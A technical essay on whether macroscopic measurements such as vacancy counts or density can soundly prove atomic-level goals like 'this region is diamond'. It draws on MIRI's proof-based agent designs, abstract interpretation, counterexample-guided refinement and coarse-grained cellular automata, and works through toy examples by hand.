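# Coarse-graining atomic goal predicates into macroscopic conditions that can be checked and proved

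## Proving that an action achieves a goal stated in atoms

Coarse-graining replaces a detailed description of a physical system with a shorter one that keeps a few quantities and discards the rest. An engineer who describes a gas by its pressure and temperature, or a crystal by its density and purity, has coarse-grained it. The discarded details usually don't matter, but they start to when somebody states a goal about the atoms themselves and asks for a proof that an action will achieve it. Nobody can carry out such a proof atom by atom for an object large enough to see, so the proof has to use the coarse quantities. It is then an open question whether a result about density or purity establishes anything about the atoms. Physicists, computer scientists who verify programs, and researchers in AI alignment (the study of how to make AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend) have each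 worked on parts of this question.

A *microstate* is a complete description of a system at the finest level of detail in the model. In a classical model of matter, it lists the element, position and velocity of every atom; a quantum model has a different kind of microstate. A *goal predicate*, G, is a condition that each microstate either satisfies or fails. A *macrostate* is a set of values for the chosen macroscopic variables, such as density, chemical composition and the number of defects per cubic centimetre. The *coarse-graining map*, c, takes each microstate to its macrostate. Enormous numbers of microstates share one macrostate. For example, moving a single nitrogen impurity from one place in a diamond to another changes none of those three variables.

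### The diamond example

Alignment researchers often use diamond as the example of a goal with an exact physical definition. Arbital's *Diamond maximizer*, an entry in a wiki on AI alignment, poses the problem of writing a program that would create as much diamond as possible if run on an unphysically large but finite computer. It uses diamond because diamond is simple, unlike human values. The problem is still unsolved, which suggests that the complexity of human values is not the only reason it is hard to give an AI system the right goal.

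Arbital measures the amount of diamond by the number of carbon atoms covalently bonded to exactly four other carbon atoms, where a carbon atom is any nucleus with six protons, however many neutrons it has. The agent's utility is the total time that carbon atoms spend bonded this way over the history of the universe. The entry lets the reader use any precise definition of "bound" that rewards only what we would recognise as diamond.

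A yes-or-no version is easier to prove things about. Given a region of space and a fraction f, say 0.99, the predicate G holds of a microstate when the region contains atoms and at least a fraction f of them are carbon atoms bonded to exactly four other carbon atoms. To keep G computable, two carbon atoms count as bonded when their nuclei lie within 1.9 ångströms of each other (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre). In diamond the nearest neighbours are about 1.54 ångströms away and the next nearest about 2.52, so the exact cut-off between them hardly matters. A carbon atom in graphite has only three near neighbours, so it doesn't count towards the fraction.

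Written out in full, G takes a few lines, and the lines stay the same whether the region holds a thousand atoms or 10^23.

### An agent that acts only on a checked proof

An agent whose actions depend on formal proofs, for example, would need a proof of G. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation in Berkeley, studied such agents. *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) describes a design called the suggester-verifier architecture, which pairs a clever but not fully trusted suggester with a simple verifier that anyone can inspect.

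1. The agent receives an observation, o. A fixed *fallback policy* assigns a default action to every observation; call the default here d.
2. The *suggester*, the untrusted component, reads o. It returns either an error value or a proposed action a together with a formal proof.
3. The proof must end in one particular sentence, the *target theorem*: EU(o, a) ≥ EU(o, d). EU(o, a) stands for the expected utility of taking action a after observing o, on a scale from 0 to 1.
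4. The *verifier* checks the proof, line by line, in a fixed formal theory such as ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory.
5. If the proof is valid, the agent takes action a. If the suggester returned an error or a faulty proof, the agent takes d.

The agent takes either its fallback policy's default action or an action with a proof that it is at least as good. So anyone who believes the theorems of the formal theory should believe that the agent does no worse than its fallback policy, whatever the suggester proposes. Fallenstein and Soares recommend "do nothing" as a starting fallback because they think it is at least unlikely to destroy the world, while the suggester is responsible for finding actions that do good.

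The goal enters through the definition of EU and nowhere else. For diamond, one natural definition uses two further ingredients: a probability distribution over the microstates compatible with o, and a law of motion Φ, where Φ_a(x) is the microstate that x turns into by some fixed time after the agent takes action a. Then

EU(o, a) = the probability, given o, that G(Φ_a(x)) is true.

The target theorem now compares the probability that the region ends up as diamond if the agent acts with the probability that it does so if the agent falls back. The sentence to be proved includes the atomic definition of diamond, the laws of physics and the agent's uncertainty. Fallenstein and Soares write that the function contains essentially all of the agent's model of its environment. They add that the agent never has to evaluate the function for a particular observation and action. The suggester and the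 verifier need only its definition in the language of set theory.

This theorem guarantees less than it may seem to. If doing nothing gives no diamond, then EU(o, d) is zero, and the target theorem is true of every action, including one that burns down the laboratory, because no probability is below zero. Comparing an action with the fallback protects only what the utility function includes, so a utility function that includes only diamond does not protect the laboratory.

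*Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, 2013), an earlier MIRI paper, uses a stricter rule, under which the agent takes an action only if it can prove that the action implies G. This rule has no fallback, so a valid proof establishes the goal itself. When such an agent considers building a successor that uses the same proof system, it needs to know that whatever the successor proves is true. Löb's theorem prevents a consistent system from proving this about itself, a problem called the "Löbian obstacle". *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) gives this obstacle as a reason to study agents that maximise expected utility instead.

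Applied to matter, the strict rule is hard to satisfy because "this action implies G" must hold in every situation compatible with what the agent has observed. If one of those situations contains a cracked seal that the gauges do not detect, the implication is false and the agent does not act. An agent using the expected-utility version can assign the cracked seal a small probability and still act, but someone has to supply that probability and defend it.

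### Source code and furnaces

Fallenstein and Soares designed their agent to study when an AI system could justify rewriting itself, not to make crystals. They wrote that formal logic is "not a good tool to reason about the physical environment", though it is a natural one for reasoning about the source code of the agent's future versions. They called it unrealistic to assume that an agent would reason about its surroundings in this way. A year later, in an abstract that MIRI's *New report* (2015) reproduces, they judged it unlikely that real agents would base their behaviour entirely on formal proofs, but still considered proof the best formal model of abstract reasoning then available.

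The difference shows in the paper's worked example, where the agent considers an action that will replace its current policy with a new one. The proof of the target theorem uses two premises about the world. The first is an equation that splits the action's utility into what happens after each possible next observation, given that the new policy is in force by then, plus a term for the chance that the boundary between agent and environment breaks down. The second is that the new fallback policy would do at least as well as the old one. The paper assumes that the formal theory proves both. The rest of the argument is about code, specifically what a program does when it receives a valid proof.

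So Fallenstein and Soares assume the physical part of the problem, namely that the memory cells take the new values and the machine keeps running the program it holds. This is reasonable for a working computer, because its makers worked hard to make it true. No one has done that work for diamond, so almost everything the suggester has to prove is the kind of physical claim that Fallenstein and Soares assumed.

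This pattern still works well when the thing to be checked is a program. *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* (Amin, 2026) describes systems in which a proposer, which may be a language model, suggests changes, and a small trusted gate admits only those that come with the required evidence. In one of these systems, a user's program may change the rules of the interpreter that runs it if a proof checker confirms that the change extends the old behaviour without disturbing it. The gate admits a rule under which applying a number means multiplying by it, so that the expression (2 3 4), previously meaningless, evaluates to 24. It refuses a change that would double every numeric result, because there is no proof that the change is harmless. Since an interpreter is a formal object, a proof about its definition holds for the interpreter itself, apart from faults in the hardware. A furnace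 has no official definition, so somebody has to write a description of it, and the theorem is about that description.

Another option is to test an action instead of proving that it works. Sakana AI's *The Darwin Gödel Machine* presents a system that rewrites its own code and scores each new version by its performance on tasks. The equivalent for diamond is to run the furnace and measure what comes out, which is how people learn to make diamond. Trials give good evidence about actions like those already tried, but weaker evidence about a new action found by a powerful search. If an action can be taken only once, it can't be tested beforehand.

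### What the atoms cost

Diamond has a density of about 3.51 grams per cubic centimetre, and 12.01 grams of carbon contain 6.02 × 10^23 atoms, so one cubic centimetre of diamond holds about 1.8 × 10^23 atoms. Storing an atom's position and velocity takes six numbers, or 48 bytes at 8 bytes per number. The whole crystal would need about 8 × 10^24 bytes, enough to fill about 280 billion 30-terabyte disk drives.

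Figures of this size combine three obstacles with different causes and remedies, so they should not end the discussion, as they tend to. *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) uses chess to show what it takes to understand a problem before solving it. We can write a predicate that describes checkmate and describe play as a tree of moves, even though the full tree is far too large to build. A chess player can see the whole board and tell at a glance whether it shows checkmate, so the only difficulty is working out what will happen next. When the goal is to make diamond, it is also difficult to observe the state and to check whether it meets the goal.

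If the microstate is already known, a program can evaluate G by sorting the atoms into small cells, looking for each atom's neighbours in its own cell and the adjoining ones, and keeping a count. The work grows in proportion to the number of atoms. At a thousand operations per atom, a machine that performs 10^18 operations a second, as the largest supercomputers do, would need between five and six years. That is long but not absurd, and storing the data is a bigger problem than the arithmetic. An approximate answer takes far less computation. If the program can look up any atom directly, a random sample of about 73,000 atoms gives the fraction to within one percentage point, with less than one chance in a million of a larger error, however large the crystal is. The exact count matters only when the true fraction is very close to f.

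The program above takes a list of atoms as input, but an agent's model of the world may not contain one. Soares and Fallenstein imagine rating a system by how much diamond exists after it has acted, with diamond specified as an atomic structure and the world model given as an arbitrary computer program. Something in the running program may correspond to carbon atoms, but it isn't labeled. They call finding it *ontology identification*, and it gets harder if physics turns out to have a deeper level than the one at which the goal was written.

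Faster computers do not help with the separate problem of knowing the microstate. Instruments that locate single atoms work on surfaces and on minute samples. For a visible crystal, a laboratory has its weight, dimensions, X-ray diffraction pattern and light absorption. These are averages over huge numbers of atoms, so they are already coarse variables. Better instruments would still leave the problem of storing the description. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, point out that an agent inside the world has to rely on models that fit within that world. At 48 bytes, or 384 bits, per atom, even a memory that stored one bit in every atom, packed as tightly as diamond, would need 384 cubic centimetres to describe one cubic centimetre of diamond. An agent that keeps its records in this form cannot hold a complete description of its own memory, let alone of the room around it.

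Predicting an action's result by simulating every atom would also take far too long. The atoms in diamond vibrate with periods down to about 25 femtoseconds (a femtosecond is 10^-15 seconds), so simulations that follow individual atoms usually advance in steps of about one femtosecond. Simulating one second of the crystal takes 10^15 steps, or 1.8 × 10^38 updates of single atoms. A machine that made 10^18 updates a second would need more than five trillion years, roughly 400 times the age of the universe. Growing a cubic centimetre of diamond can take weeks, and the simulation would also have to include the gas and the reactor.

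A faster computer would not make the calculation accurate either. Laboratories often grow diamond from a hot gas of hydrogen and methane, and collisions between molecules magnify small errors. If the calculation misplaces a molecule slightly, the molecule leaves its next collision at a slightly wrong angle, and the error grows until the collision after that. In air at ordinary pressure, each collision multiplies the error by more than a hundred. An 8-byte number holds about sixteen digits, so none of them are correct after fewer than ten collisions, which take a nanosecond or two. At the lower pressures common in diamond growth, collisions are less frequent, but each one magnifies the error more.

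Even without tracking the molecules, people who run these reactors can predict with some confidence that diamond will form, using only the temperature, pressure and mix of gases. The goal depends on the final arrangement only through a count, and many different histories may lead to nearly the same count. Whether they do is a fact about the process that someone has to establish.

### Why size does not rule out a proof

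A proof can cover every member of a set without listing any of them, so being unable to write down the states of 10^23 atoms doesn't rule out a proof about them. The schoolbook proof that the first n whole numbers add up to n(n + 1)/2 covers infinitely many cases in a few lines, and a proof that a sorting program works covers every list it could be given. The design of Fallenstein and Soares already depends on this, because the verifier checks a theorem about EU without anyone computing EU.

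For example, suppose a region of N atoms lies inside a larger diamond crystal, where every lattice site holds an atom bonded to its four neighbours. Of the atoms in the region or directly bonded to it, k are not carbon. Each of these foreign atoms fails the diamond condition and makes at most four carbon neighbours fail it too. So at least N − 5k atoms in the region are carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms, and G holds whenever 1 − 5k/N is at least f. If k/N is one in a million, the fraction is at least 0.999995.

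The argument takes three steps whether there are a thousand atoms or 10^23. It holds for every arrangement of the foreign atoms, so it doesn't require knowing where they are. N and k are coarse variables, and the inference from them to G is valid for every microstate consistent with their values. This makes the argument a small example of what computer scientists call a sound abstraction.

The proof is short because the premise supplies a regularity. Without it, the proof would get longer as the number of atoms grew. Most long strings of digits have no description much shorter than themselves. There are so few short descriptions that fewer than one binary string in a thousand can be shortened by more than ten bits. The same is true of microstates written out as strings. A proof about one particular disordered microstate would have to include a description of it, and for nearly all of them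 that description is about as long as the microstate written out in full. Proofs about visible matter therefore have to concern sets of microstates that can be described briefly, such as "every microstate with at most k foreign atoms".

The lattice example also leaves out the action. It starts from a finished crystal with every site filled, and no weighing or X-ray measurement strictly implies that premise, though both can support it. A proof of the kind that Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's rule demands has to start earlier, with the reactor cold and the gas still in its bottles, and it has the form

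for every microstate x compatible with the observation o, G(Φ_a(x)) is true.

Proving this sentence requires an argument about what the law of motion does to a whole set of arrangements at once, though it doesn't require listing them. The set contains every arrangement of gas, seed crystal and reactor wall that would have given the same readings, including some in which the seed has a hidden crack or the methane carries a contaminant below the detector's threshold. If any of these arrangements ends in soot, the sentence is false, so it can't be proved in any sound theory.

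## When a coarse description settles an atomic predicate

The sentence to be proved combines a claim about the law of motion with a claim about a single moment. The second claim is that if an object gives certain readings, its atoms satisfy G. It can be studied on a finished object, without considering actions or dynamics. The tools come from abstract interpretation, a theory that Patrick and Radhia Cousot began developing in the 1970s to prove facts about computer programs without running them.

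A toy crystal makes the ideas easy to check by hand. It is a 10 × 10 grid of sites with wrapped edges, so the last site in each row or column is next to the first and every site has four neighbours. Three sites are empty (*vacancies*), and atoms fill the rest. A site is *fully bonded* if it and its four neighbours are all filled. A microstate specifies which sites are empty, and the goal is that at least m sites are fully bonded. The only instrument counts the vacancies, so it reads 3 for all 161,700 ways to place them.

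### Two maps between microstates and macrostates

Let X be the set of all microstates and Y the set of all macrostates, so that the coarse-graining map c takes each x in X to a macrostate c(x) in Y. Two further maps work on sets:

- The *concretization* γ(B) of a set B of macrostates is the set of all microstates x for which c(x) is in B. For a single macrostate y, write γ(y).
- The *abstraction* α(S) of a set S of microstates is the set of all macrostates c(x) with x in S.

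On the grid, γ(3) is the set of all 161,700 arrangements with three vacancies. If S contains only one of them, say the three vacancies side by side, then α(S) = {3} and γ(α(S)) is again the set of all 161,700. Mapping a set of microstates to macrostates and back never loses a microstate, but it usually adds many.

The two maps are linked by a rule that holds for every S and every B:

α(S) ⊆ B if and only if S ⊆ γ(B),

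where ⊆ means "is contained in". The rule is true because both sides say the same thing, that every microstate in S has its macrostate in B. Mathematicians call a pair of maps linked in this way a *Galois connection*. Cousot and Cousot (2014), in *A Galois Connection Calculus for Abstract Interpretation*, give each direction of the rule a meaning. Read from left to right, it expresses soundness: if B includes every macrostate of S, then γ(B) includes every microstate of S. Read from right to left, it makes α(S) the best abstraction, since any B that safely describes S has to contain α(S).

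The Cousots' founding paper of 1977 did not use the term "Galois connection". *A Personal Historical Perspective on Abstract Interpretation* (Cousot, 2024) recalls that they had not yet reached the relevant section of Garrett Birkhoff's book on lattices. Their 1979 paper showed that Galois connections are one of several equivalent ways to say that every property has a best over-approximation. Some earlier authors had postulated rules for calculating with coarse properties. The Cousots proved theirs correct against a formal definition of what a program does, and in doing so found mistakes in the earlier papers, including a wrong rule for calculating with plus and minus signs. Likewise, a statement about density implies something about atoms only after somebody has defined γ, the map from each density statement to the atomic configurations it allows.

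A computer cannot store an arbitrary set of macrostates, so practical systems use sets with short descriptions. The Cousots' first example was the interval, which keeps only a lowest and a highest value. If a crystal has either no vacancies or three, the smallest interval covering both cases is [0, 3], which also includes one and two. Intervals also lose relations between variables. Suppose a test shows that a crystal has at most ten defects, counting vacancies and foreign atoms together. Separate intervals for the two counts allow up to ten of each, so a proof has to cover up to twenty defects in total.

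Bagnara, Hill and Zaffanella, in *Applications of Polyhedral Computations to the Analysis and Verification*, survey a remedy that describes sets by linear inequalities, which can directly express that the sum is at most ten. This requires more computation, and a best description may not exist. A disc, for instance, has no smallest polygon around it, because cutting off a corner always gives a smaller one. Every polygon that contains the disc is still sound, but someone has to pick one. According to Cousot (2003), avoiding this choice requires the family of describable sets to contain the intersection of any of its members. Such a family always includes the set of all states, which he labels "I don't know".

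### Which way to round

Write G for the set of microstates that satisfy the goal as well as for the predicate itself. Let S be the set of microstates that may occur, given everything known about the object, and let A be the set of macrostates that the coarse analysis allows. The goal also needs a coarse version:

G♭ = {y : γ(y) ⊆ G}.

G♭ is the set of macrostates whose microstates all satisfy G. The flat sign indicates rounding down, since G♭ excludes any macrostate with even one microstate that fails G.

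A sound proof that every microstate in S satisfies G needs two facts. The first is S ⊆ γ(A), meaning that A over-approximates what may occur. The second is A ⊆ G♭, which can be checked using only macrostates. Let x be any microstate in S. By the first fact, c(x) is in A, so by the second it is in G♭. Everything in γ(c(x)) therefore satisfies G, including x.

The argument fails if either rounding goes the other way. Rounding the goal up, for example, means accepting every macrostate that contains at least one good microstate. If the goal is at least 88 fully bonded sites, a reading of three vacancies passes, because three vacancies packed into an L shape leave 90 such sites. But three scattered vacancies leave only 85, which falls short of the goal. This check therefore shows only that the reading is consistent with the goal.

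The other error is to leave out some possibilities. If the crystal may have three or four vacancies but the analysis allows only three, "at least 85" passes the check, although four scattered vacancies leave only 80. In program analysis, Cousot describes an extrapolation method that can produce a set smaller than the set of reachable states, in which case the resulting "invariant" is false. Tests also under-approximate, because they cover only some of the cases that can arise.

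Under-approximation is the right tool for proving that something can go wrong. *Abstract interpretation, Hoare logic, and incorrectness logic for quantum programs* (Feng and Li, 2022) compares Hoare logic, which over-approximates, with incorrectness logic, which under-approximates. In Hoare logic, the condition written after a program must cover every state in which the program can finish, whereas in incorrectness logic, the program must be able to reach every state that meets the condition. If one of those reachable states violates the goal, the fault is real. Failing to prove a plan safe does not prove it unsafe, so an agent that wanted to reject a plan with certainty would need a statement in incorrectness logic.

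Under the definition of G♭, a macrostate y that no microstate fits satisfies every goal, because γ(y) is empty and the empty set is contained in every G. For example, the impossible reading "101 vacancies" on a grid of 100 sites "proves" any goal. *Formalizing Cyber–Physical System Model Transformation via Abstract Interpretation* (Jarus, Sedigh Sarvestani and Hurson, 2019), which applies abstract interpretation to models of systems such as power grids, reserves a special element for contradictory requirements. If one requirement puts a component's reliability between 0.8 and 1.0 and another puts it between 0.75 and 0.9, together they put it between 0.8 and 0.9. If the two ranges do not overlap, no component can meet both requirements. A verifier for physical plans should reject contradictory readings before it checks the goal.

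### True, false and unknown

Each vacancy stops a cross of five sites from being fully bonded: its own site and the four around it. Three crosses cover at most 15 sites, so at least 85 sites are fully bonded in any arrangement, and exactly 85 are when the vacancies are far apart.

At most 90 sites are fully bonded, because the three crosses together cover at least 10. Two crosses share at most two sites, and they share two only when their vacancies touch at a side or a corner, so the shared sites, added over the three pairs, total at most six. If the total is five or less, the crosses cover at least 15 − 5 = 10 sites. If it is six, all three vacancies touch one another, so they form an L inside a two-by-two square. The vacancy at the corner of the L then lies in all three crosses, so subtracting six removes it from the count. Adding it back gives 15 − 6 + 1 = 10 sites.

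The reading 3 therefore proves "at least 85" and refutes "at least 91". It does not settle "at least 88", which is true of 4,000 of the 161,700 arrangements and false of the rest. In general, provided γ(y) is not empty, a macrostate y gives one of three answers about G:

- *true*, if every microstate in γ(y) satisfies G;
- *false*, if none does;
- *unknown*, if some do and some don't.

"Unknown" means that the reading doesn't settle the predicate, although the crystal has a definite number of fully bonded sites. An agent that acts only on proof must treat "unknown" as it treats "false", even when most of the arrangements consistent with the reading satisfy the predicate.

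The abstraction is *exact* for G when no macrostate gives the answer "unknown". This happens when G is a union of whole sets γ(y), that is, when microstates with the same macrostate are either all in G or all outside it. Exactness depends on the goal as well as the variables. The number of vacancies is exact for the goal "at most five vacancies", but not for "at least 88 fully bonded sites".

An answer can also be unknown because the reading is vague. Suppose the goal is at least 85 fully bonded sites and the instrument reports "either 3 vacancies or 20". Three vacancies guarantee the goal and twenty rule it out, so a more precise instrument would settle the answer. It would not help with "at least 88", where the vacancy count is already exact and the answer depends on where the vacancies are.

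### Precision lost in the calculation

A proof about a complicated object usually calculates with coarse variables in several steps, and each step can lose information. Let f be an operation on arrangements, such as filling one vacancy, and let f(S) be the set of arrangements it produces from those in S. We can find the resulting macrostates exactly by applying f to the members of S and coarse-graining the outcome, which gives α(f(S)). If we know only α(S), we have to apply f to every microstate whose macrostate is in α(S) and then coarse-grain, which gives α(f(γ(α(S)))). This coarse result always contains the exact one, and the abstraction is *complete* for f when the two are equal for every S.

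Filling one vacancy turns three vacancies into two wherever they are, so the number of vacancies is complete for this operation, at least on crystals that have a vacancy to fill. The number is not complete for the operation that empties every site next to a vacancy. Three vacancies in an L become ten, but someone who knows only that there were three has to allow any number from ten to fifteen.

According to *Model Checking as Program Verification by Abstract Interpretation* (2025), an analysis with a complete abstraction cannot raise false alarms about properties that its coarse variables can express. But a calculation that tracks only the number of vacancies, even exactly, doesn't settle a goal that depends on their positions. Ruling out false alarms about an atomic goal therefore requires both macrostates that settle the goal and a complete calculation.

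Completeness is uncommon, as Giacobazzi, Ranzato and Scozzari acknowledge in *Making abstract interpretations complete* (2000). *Making Abstract Domains Condensing*, a later paper from the same group, explains that completeness depends only on the choice of abstraction. Better rules for the same variables therefore cannot produce it. For a broad class of operations, the 2000 paper shows how to make an abstraction complete by adding the least information needed. The enlarged abstraction is called its *complete shell*.

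The grid shows why a complete shell can become large. After the operation that empties neighbours, the sites still filled are exactly those that were fully bonded, so recording the number of fully bonded sites is enough to predict the new number of vacancies. But the operation also changes the number of fully bonded sites, and predicting that change takes another variable, which must itself be predicted. Adding variables in this way can eventually lead back to something close to the full microstate, which is always complete but is no longer a coarse description.

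A weaker property, *local completeness*, is often enough. It requires the two results to agree only for one particular starting set. If we know only that the grid has three vacancies, S already contains all 161,700 arrangements, so the coarse calculation adds nothing to it and the range from ten to fifteen is correct. *Elusive but Coverable* (Carpenter and Giacobazzi, 2026) proves that no algorithm can decide for every program whether a given abstraction is locally complete, unless the abstraction keeps everything or nothing. We should therefore not expect an automatic test for whether a coarse calculation has discarded something that mattered, though a particular case can still have a proof, as filling a vacancy does.

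Lost precision can make a sound analyser impractical. Cousot recalls that Airbus used Polyspace, a sound commercial analyser that produced too many false alarms. A group in Paris then built Astrée, which combined general-purpose descriptions such as intervals with others designed for particular kinds of code. Before the A380 airliner first flew, Astrée proved that the aircraft's control software was free of run-time errors. The engineers had needed variables suited to the programs they were checking, as well as soundness.

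### Splitting a macrostate

When a check ends in "unknown", the failure itself often suggests which variable is missing. *Counterexample-guided abstraction refinement* turns this into a procedure. König, Rensink and colleagues (2025), in *Counterexample-Guided Abstraction Refinement for Generalized Graph Transformation Systems*, describe it for systems that change over time. For a single moment it takes four steps:

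1. Check the goal against the macrostates that the analysis allows. If they all give "true", stop, because the goal is proved.
2. Otherwise pick a microstate x that has one of these macrostates and fails the goal. This is the *counterexample*.
3. Find out whether x could occur, that is, whether it is in S. If it could, the goal can really fail, and no choice of coarse variables will prove it.
4. If x could not occur, the counterexample is *spurious*. Add a variable that separates it from the microstates in S, and go back to step 1.

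Suppose we know that the process that makes the toy crystal leaves vacancies only in clusters, so each vacancy touches another at a side or a corner. The goal is at least 88 fully bonded sites and the reading is 3, so the first check gives "unknown". Three scattered vacancies are a counterexample, but this process cannot produce them. The number of touching pairs of vacancies is a natural variable to add, and it splits the old macrostate into four.

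| Touching pairs | Arrangements | Fully bonded sites | At least 88? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 124,900 | 85 to 87 | false |
| 1 | 34,800 | 87 or 88 | unknown |
| 2 | 1,600 | 89 | true |
| 3 | 400 | 90 | true |

If each of three vacancies touches another, there are at least two touching pairs, which proves the goal. The macrostate with one touching pair is still unsettled, but the process never produces it, so there is no need to split it further. If it did occur, one more variable would be enough to settle it, namely whether the third vacancy lies exactly two sites in a straight line from one of the touching pair. The count is 88 if it does and 87 otherwise.

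In König and colleagues' worked example, a program appends items to lists. They represent each list as a graph whose last node has a loop, and they want to show that no node ever has both a loop and a link to a next node. The first counterexample was real because the starting condition allowed nodes with two loops, so they strengthened that condition. The second was spurious, and adding the predicate it suggested gave a proof that covers lists of every length.

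The method gives each predicate the value true, false or unknown, so n predicates produce up to 3^n coarse states. The loop may also never terminate. The prototype handled only very small examples, mainly because it was slow to decide whether one condition implies another.

A program analyser can introduce any predicate it can write down, but a new physical variable is useful only if someone can measure it or has another reason to trust its value. In the toy example, nobody measured the number of touching pairs, and the proof relied on the atomic-level claim that vacancies form clusters.

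### A bound for a diamond lattice

Every site in a diamond lattice also has four neighbours, so the lower bound carries over from the grid. Suppose a region of N sites lies deep inside a larger diamond crystal that contains only carbon, and let vN be the number of vacancies in the region or directly next to it. Like a foreign atom in the previous section, each vacancy rules out at most five sites, so at least (1 − 5v)N sites are filled and have four filled neighbours. The region holds at most N atoms, so the fraction of its atoms with four carbon neighbours is at least 1 − 5v. If G requires a fraction of 0.99, showing that v is at most 0.002 proves it. If there are foreign atoms, they can be counted with the vacancies. The proof doesn't require a list of the empty sites, which at v = 0.002 would take about 4 × 10^21 bits for a cubic centimetre.

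The vacancy fraction is much better at proving this goal than at refuting it. At v = 0.1, the bound guarantees only that half the sites qualify, far short of 0.99. But if the vacancies all lie together in one large hole, nearly every remaining atom has its four neighbours and G is true. A high vacancy fraction therefore normally gives "unknown" for this goal, and almost never "false".

"Diamond lattice" also has to be stated as a condition on microstates. Suppose it means that every atom lies within 0.17 ångströms of its ideal site. Nearest neighbours are then at most 1.88 ångströms apart and next-nearest neighbours at least 2.18, so the cut-off of 1.9 ångströms in G identifies the bonds correctly in every such microstate.

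The condition must also exclude extra atoms between the lattice sites. The largest hollows in the diamond lattice have four atoms 1.54 ångströms from their centre and six more at 1.78. If an extra carbon atom were placed in one of these hollows and the others did not move, ten atoms would gain a fifth neighbour, and G requires exactly four. An inspection that counted only vacancies would therefore underestimate the damage, and 1 − 5v would no longer be a sound bound.

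### What mass and composition leave open

Suppose the laboratory knows only that an object weighs 3.51 grams and is pure carbon. Diamond and graphite both fit this description, so the fraction that G measures could be close to one or equal to zero. The laboratory therefore cannot tell from mass and composition whether the object meets the goal, however small a nonzero fraction the goal requires. More precise weighing would not help because, as Jarus and colleagues observe, nobody can derive a property from a model that does not capture it.

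Knowing the volume rules out some arrangements but doesn't settle the predicate. If the object fills one cubic centimetre, it can't be ordinary graphite, which has a density of about 2.26 grams per cubic centimetre. But γ still contains every way of placing 1.8 × 10^23 carbon atoms in that volume, including a simple cubic lattice, with an atom at each corner of a stack of tiny cubes. At the density of diamond, the cubes have edges of 1.78 ångströms, so each interior atom has six others within 1.9 ångströms, and the next nearest are 2.52 ångströms away. This lattice has the same mass, composition and density as diamond, but almost no atom in it meets the condition.

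No chemist would expect to find carbon in this cubic arrangement on a laboratory bench, because of the energy of carbon bonds. None of the three readings measures that energy, so a proof that excludes the arrangement has to include a premise about it. Deriving that premise from the laws that govern atoms is a separate problem.

Write L for the set of microstates that meet the lattice condition. What the bound establishes is

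L ∩ γ(v ≤ 0.002) ⊆ G,

where ∩ means "and also in". L cannot be dropped from this statement, because a vacancy is an empty site of a lattice, and without a lattice there are no sites to count. The coarse variable v has a definite meaning only for microstates in L. Once L is granted, the rest of the proof is a multiplication by five.

Jarus and colleagues explicitly make a comparable assumption, that certain properties correctly describe the real system because its designer determines them. The Galois connection then carries correctness from those properties to the models. For a diamond, somebody has to find out whether the crystal is in L, usually by X-ray diffraction. Diffraction averages over the whole sample, so it could miss a small pocket of graphite. The proof can still work if the pocket's size has a known limit, because the atoms inside it and the lattice atoms along its border can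 be subtracted from the count. That limit is another premise about atoms and needs its own evidence.

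## Preserving the predicate as the system evolves

A proof about a finished crystal is only part of what an agent needs. Before it acts, it has to know that the atoms will satisfy G later on, and it has to find this out by calculating with macrostates. Let Φ(x) be the microstate that x turns into after one step of time, and let Ψ be a proposed coarse law, which takes each macrostate to the next. The coarse law is exact if

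c(Φ(x)) = Ψ(c(x)) for every microstate x.

We can draw this condition as a square with x at the bottom left corner, Φ along the bottom edge, Ψ along the top edge, and c up both sides. The condition requires the square to *commute*, meaning that both routes from the bottom left to the top right end in the same macrostate.

The squares for successive steps compose, so the condition for one step gives c(Φ^t(x)) = Ψ^t(c(x)) for any number of steps t. Let G♭ be the set of macrostates whose microstates all satisfy G. If the coarse law takes the present macrostate into G♭ after t steps, then the atoms satisfy G at that time, and we can prove this without computing their paths.

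An exact coarse law exists only if microstates in the same macrostate always move to microstates that also share a macrostate. When each microstate has just one successor, the commuting condition is the same as completeness for Φ. On the toy crystal, filling one vacancy therefore has an exact coarse law, but emptying every site next to a vacancy does not.

### A worked proof on a row of cells

Israeli and Goldenfeld (2006), in *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems*, looked for commuting squares in elementary cellular automata. An elementary cellular automaton is a row of cells, each holding 0 or 1. At each step, a cell's new value depends only on its current value and those of its two neighbours. Three cells can hold eight combinations of values, and a rule assigns 0 or 1 to each combination, so there are 2^8 = 256 possible rules, numbered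 0 to 255.

Under rule 146, a cell becomes 1 if the three cells are 111, 100 or 001, and otherwise becomes 0. The resulting patterns look random. Under rule 128, a cell becomes 1 only if the three cells are 111, so every run of ones loses a cell at each end until no ones are left.

Group the cells of rule 146 into blocks of three, and let c record 1 for a block that reads 111 and 0 for any other block. Israeli and Goldenfeld found that three steps of rule 146 on the cells then amount to one step of rule 128 on the blocks. The proof is short:

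1. Suppose three adjacent cells read 111 after a step of rule 146. Their neighbourhoods before the step were three overlapping triples, covering five cells, and each triple read 111, 100 or 001.
2. If the leftmost triple read 100, the middle one began with 00 and so read 001. The rightmost then began with 01, which none of the permitted triples does. If the leftmost read 001, the middle one already began with 01.
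3. So the leftmost triple read 111. The other two then began with 11 and also read 111, which means that all five cells held 1. In the other direction, five ones always leave three ones in the middle.
4. By the same reasoning, five ones in a row require seven ones a step earlier, and seven require nine. A block therefore reads 111 after three steps exactly when the block and both its neighbours read 111 at the start, which is rule 128.

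The square commutes for every starting row, and proving this requires checking no more than nine cells at a time. If the goal is that no block is 111, and the longest run of 111 blocks is ten blocks long, rule 128 shortens that run by two blocks per coarse step. The goal therefore holds after five coarse steps, or fifteen steps of rule 146, and continues to hold.

Other predicates cannot always be decided from the coarse state. On a finite ring of cells, the coarse state determines whether the number of ones is even only if every block is 111, because a block recorded as 0 may be 000 or 001. Even "no three ones in a row" is undecided when all the blocks are recorded as 0, because three or four ones can straddle a boundary between blocks. However, a short extra argument shows that this predicate holds after one more step of rule 146. Five ones in a row would contain a whole block, so no run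 is longer than four, and the extra step cuts that maximum to two.

The macrostate here discards details that strongly affect how individual cells evolve. When Israeli and Goldenfeld changed a few cells inside blocks recorded as 0, the difference spread through the row without limit, yet the coarse histories with and without the change were identical. Therefore, sensitivity to small disturbances, like that of the gas in a diamond reactor, doesn't by itself rule out an exact coarse law.

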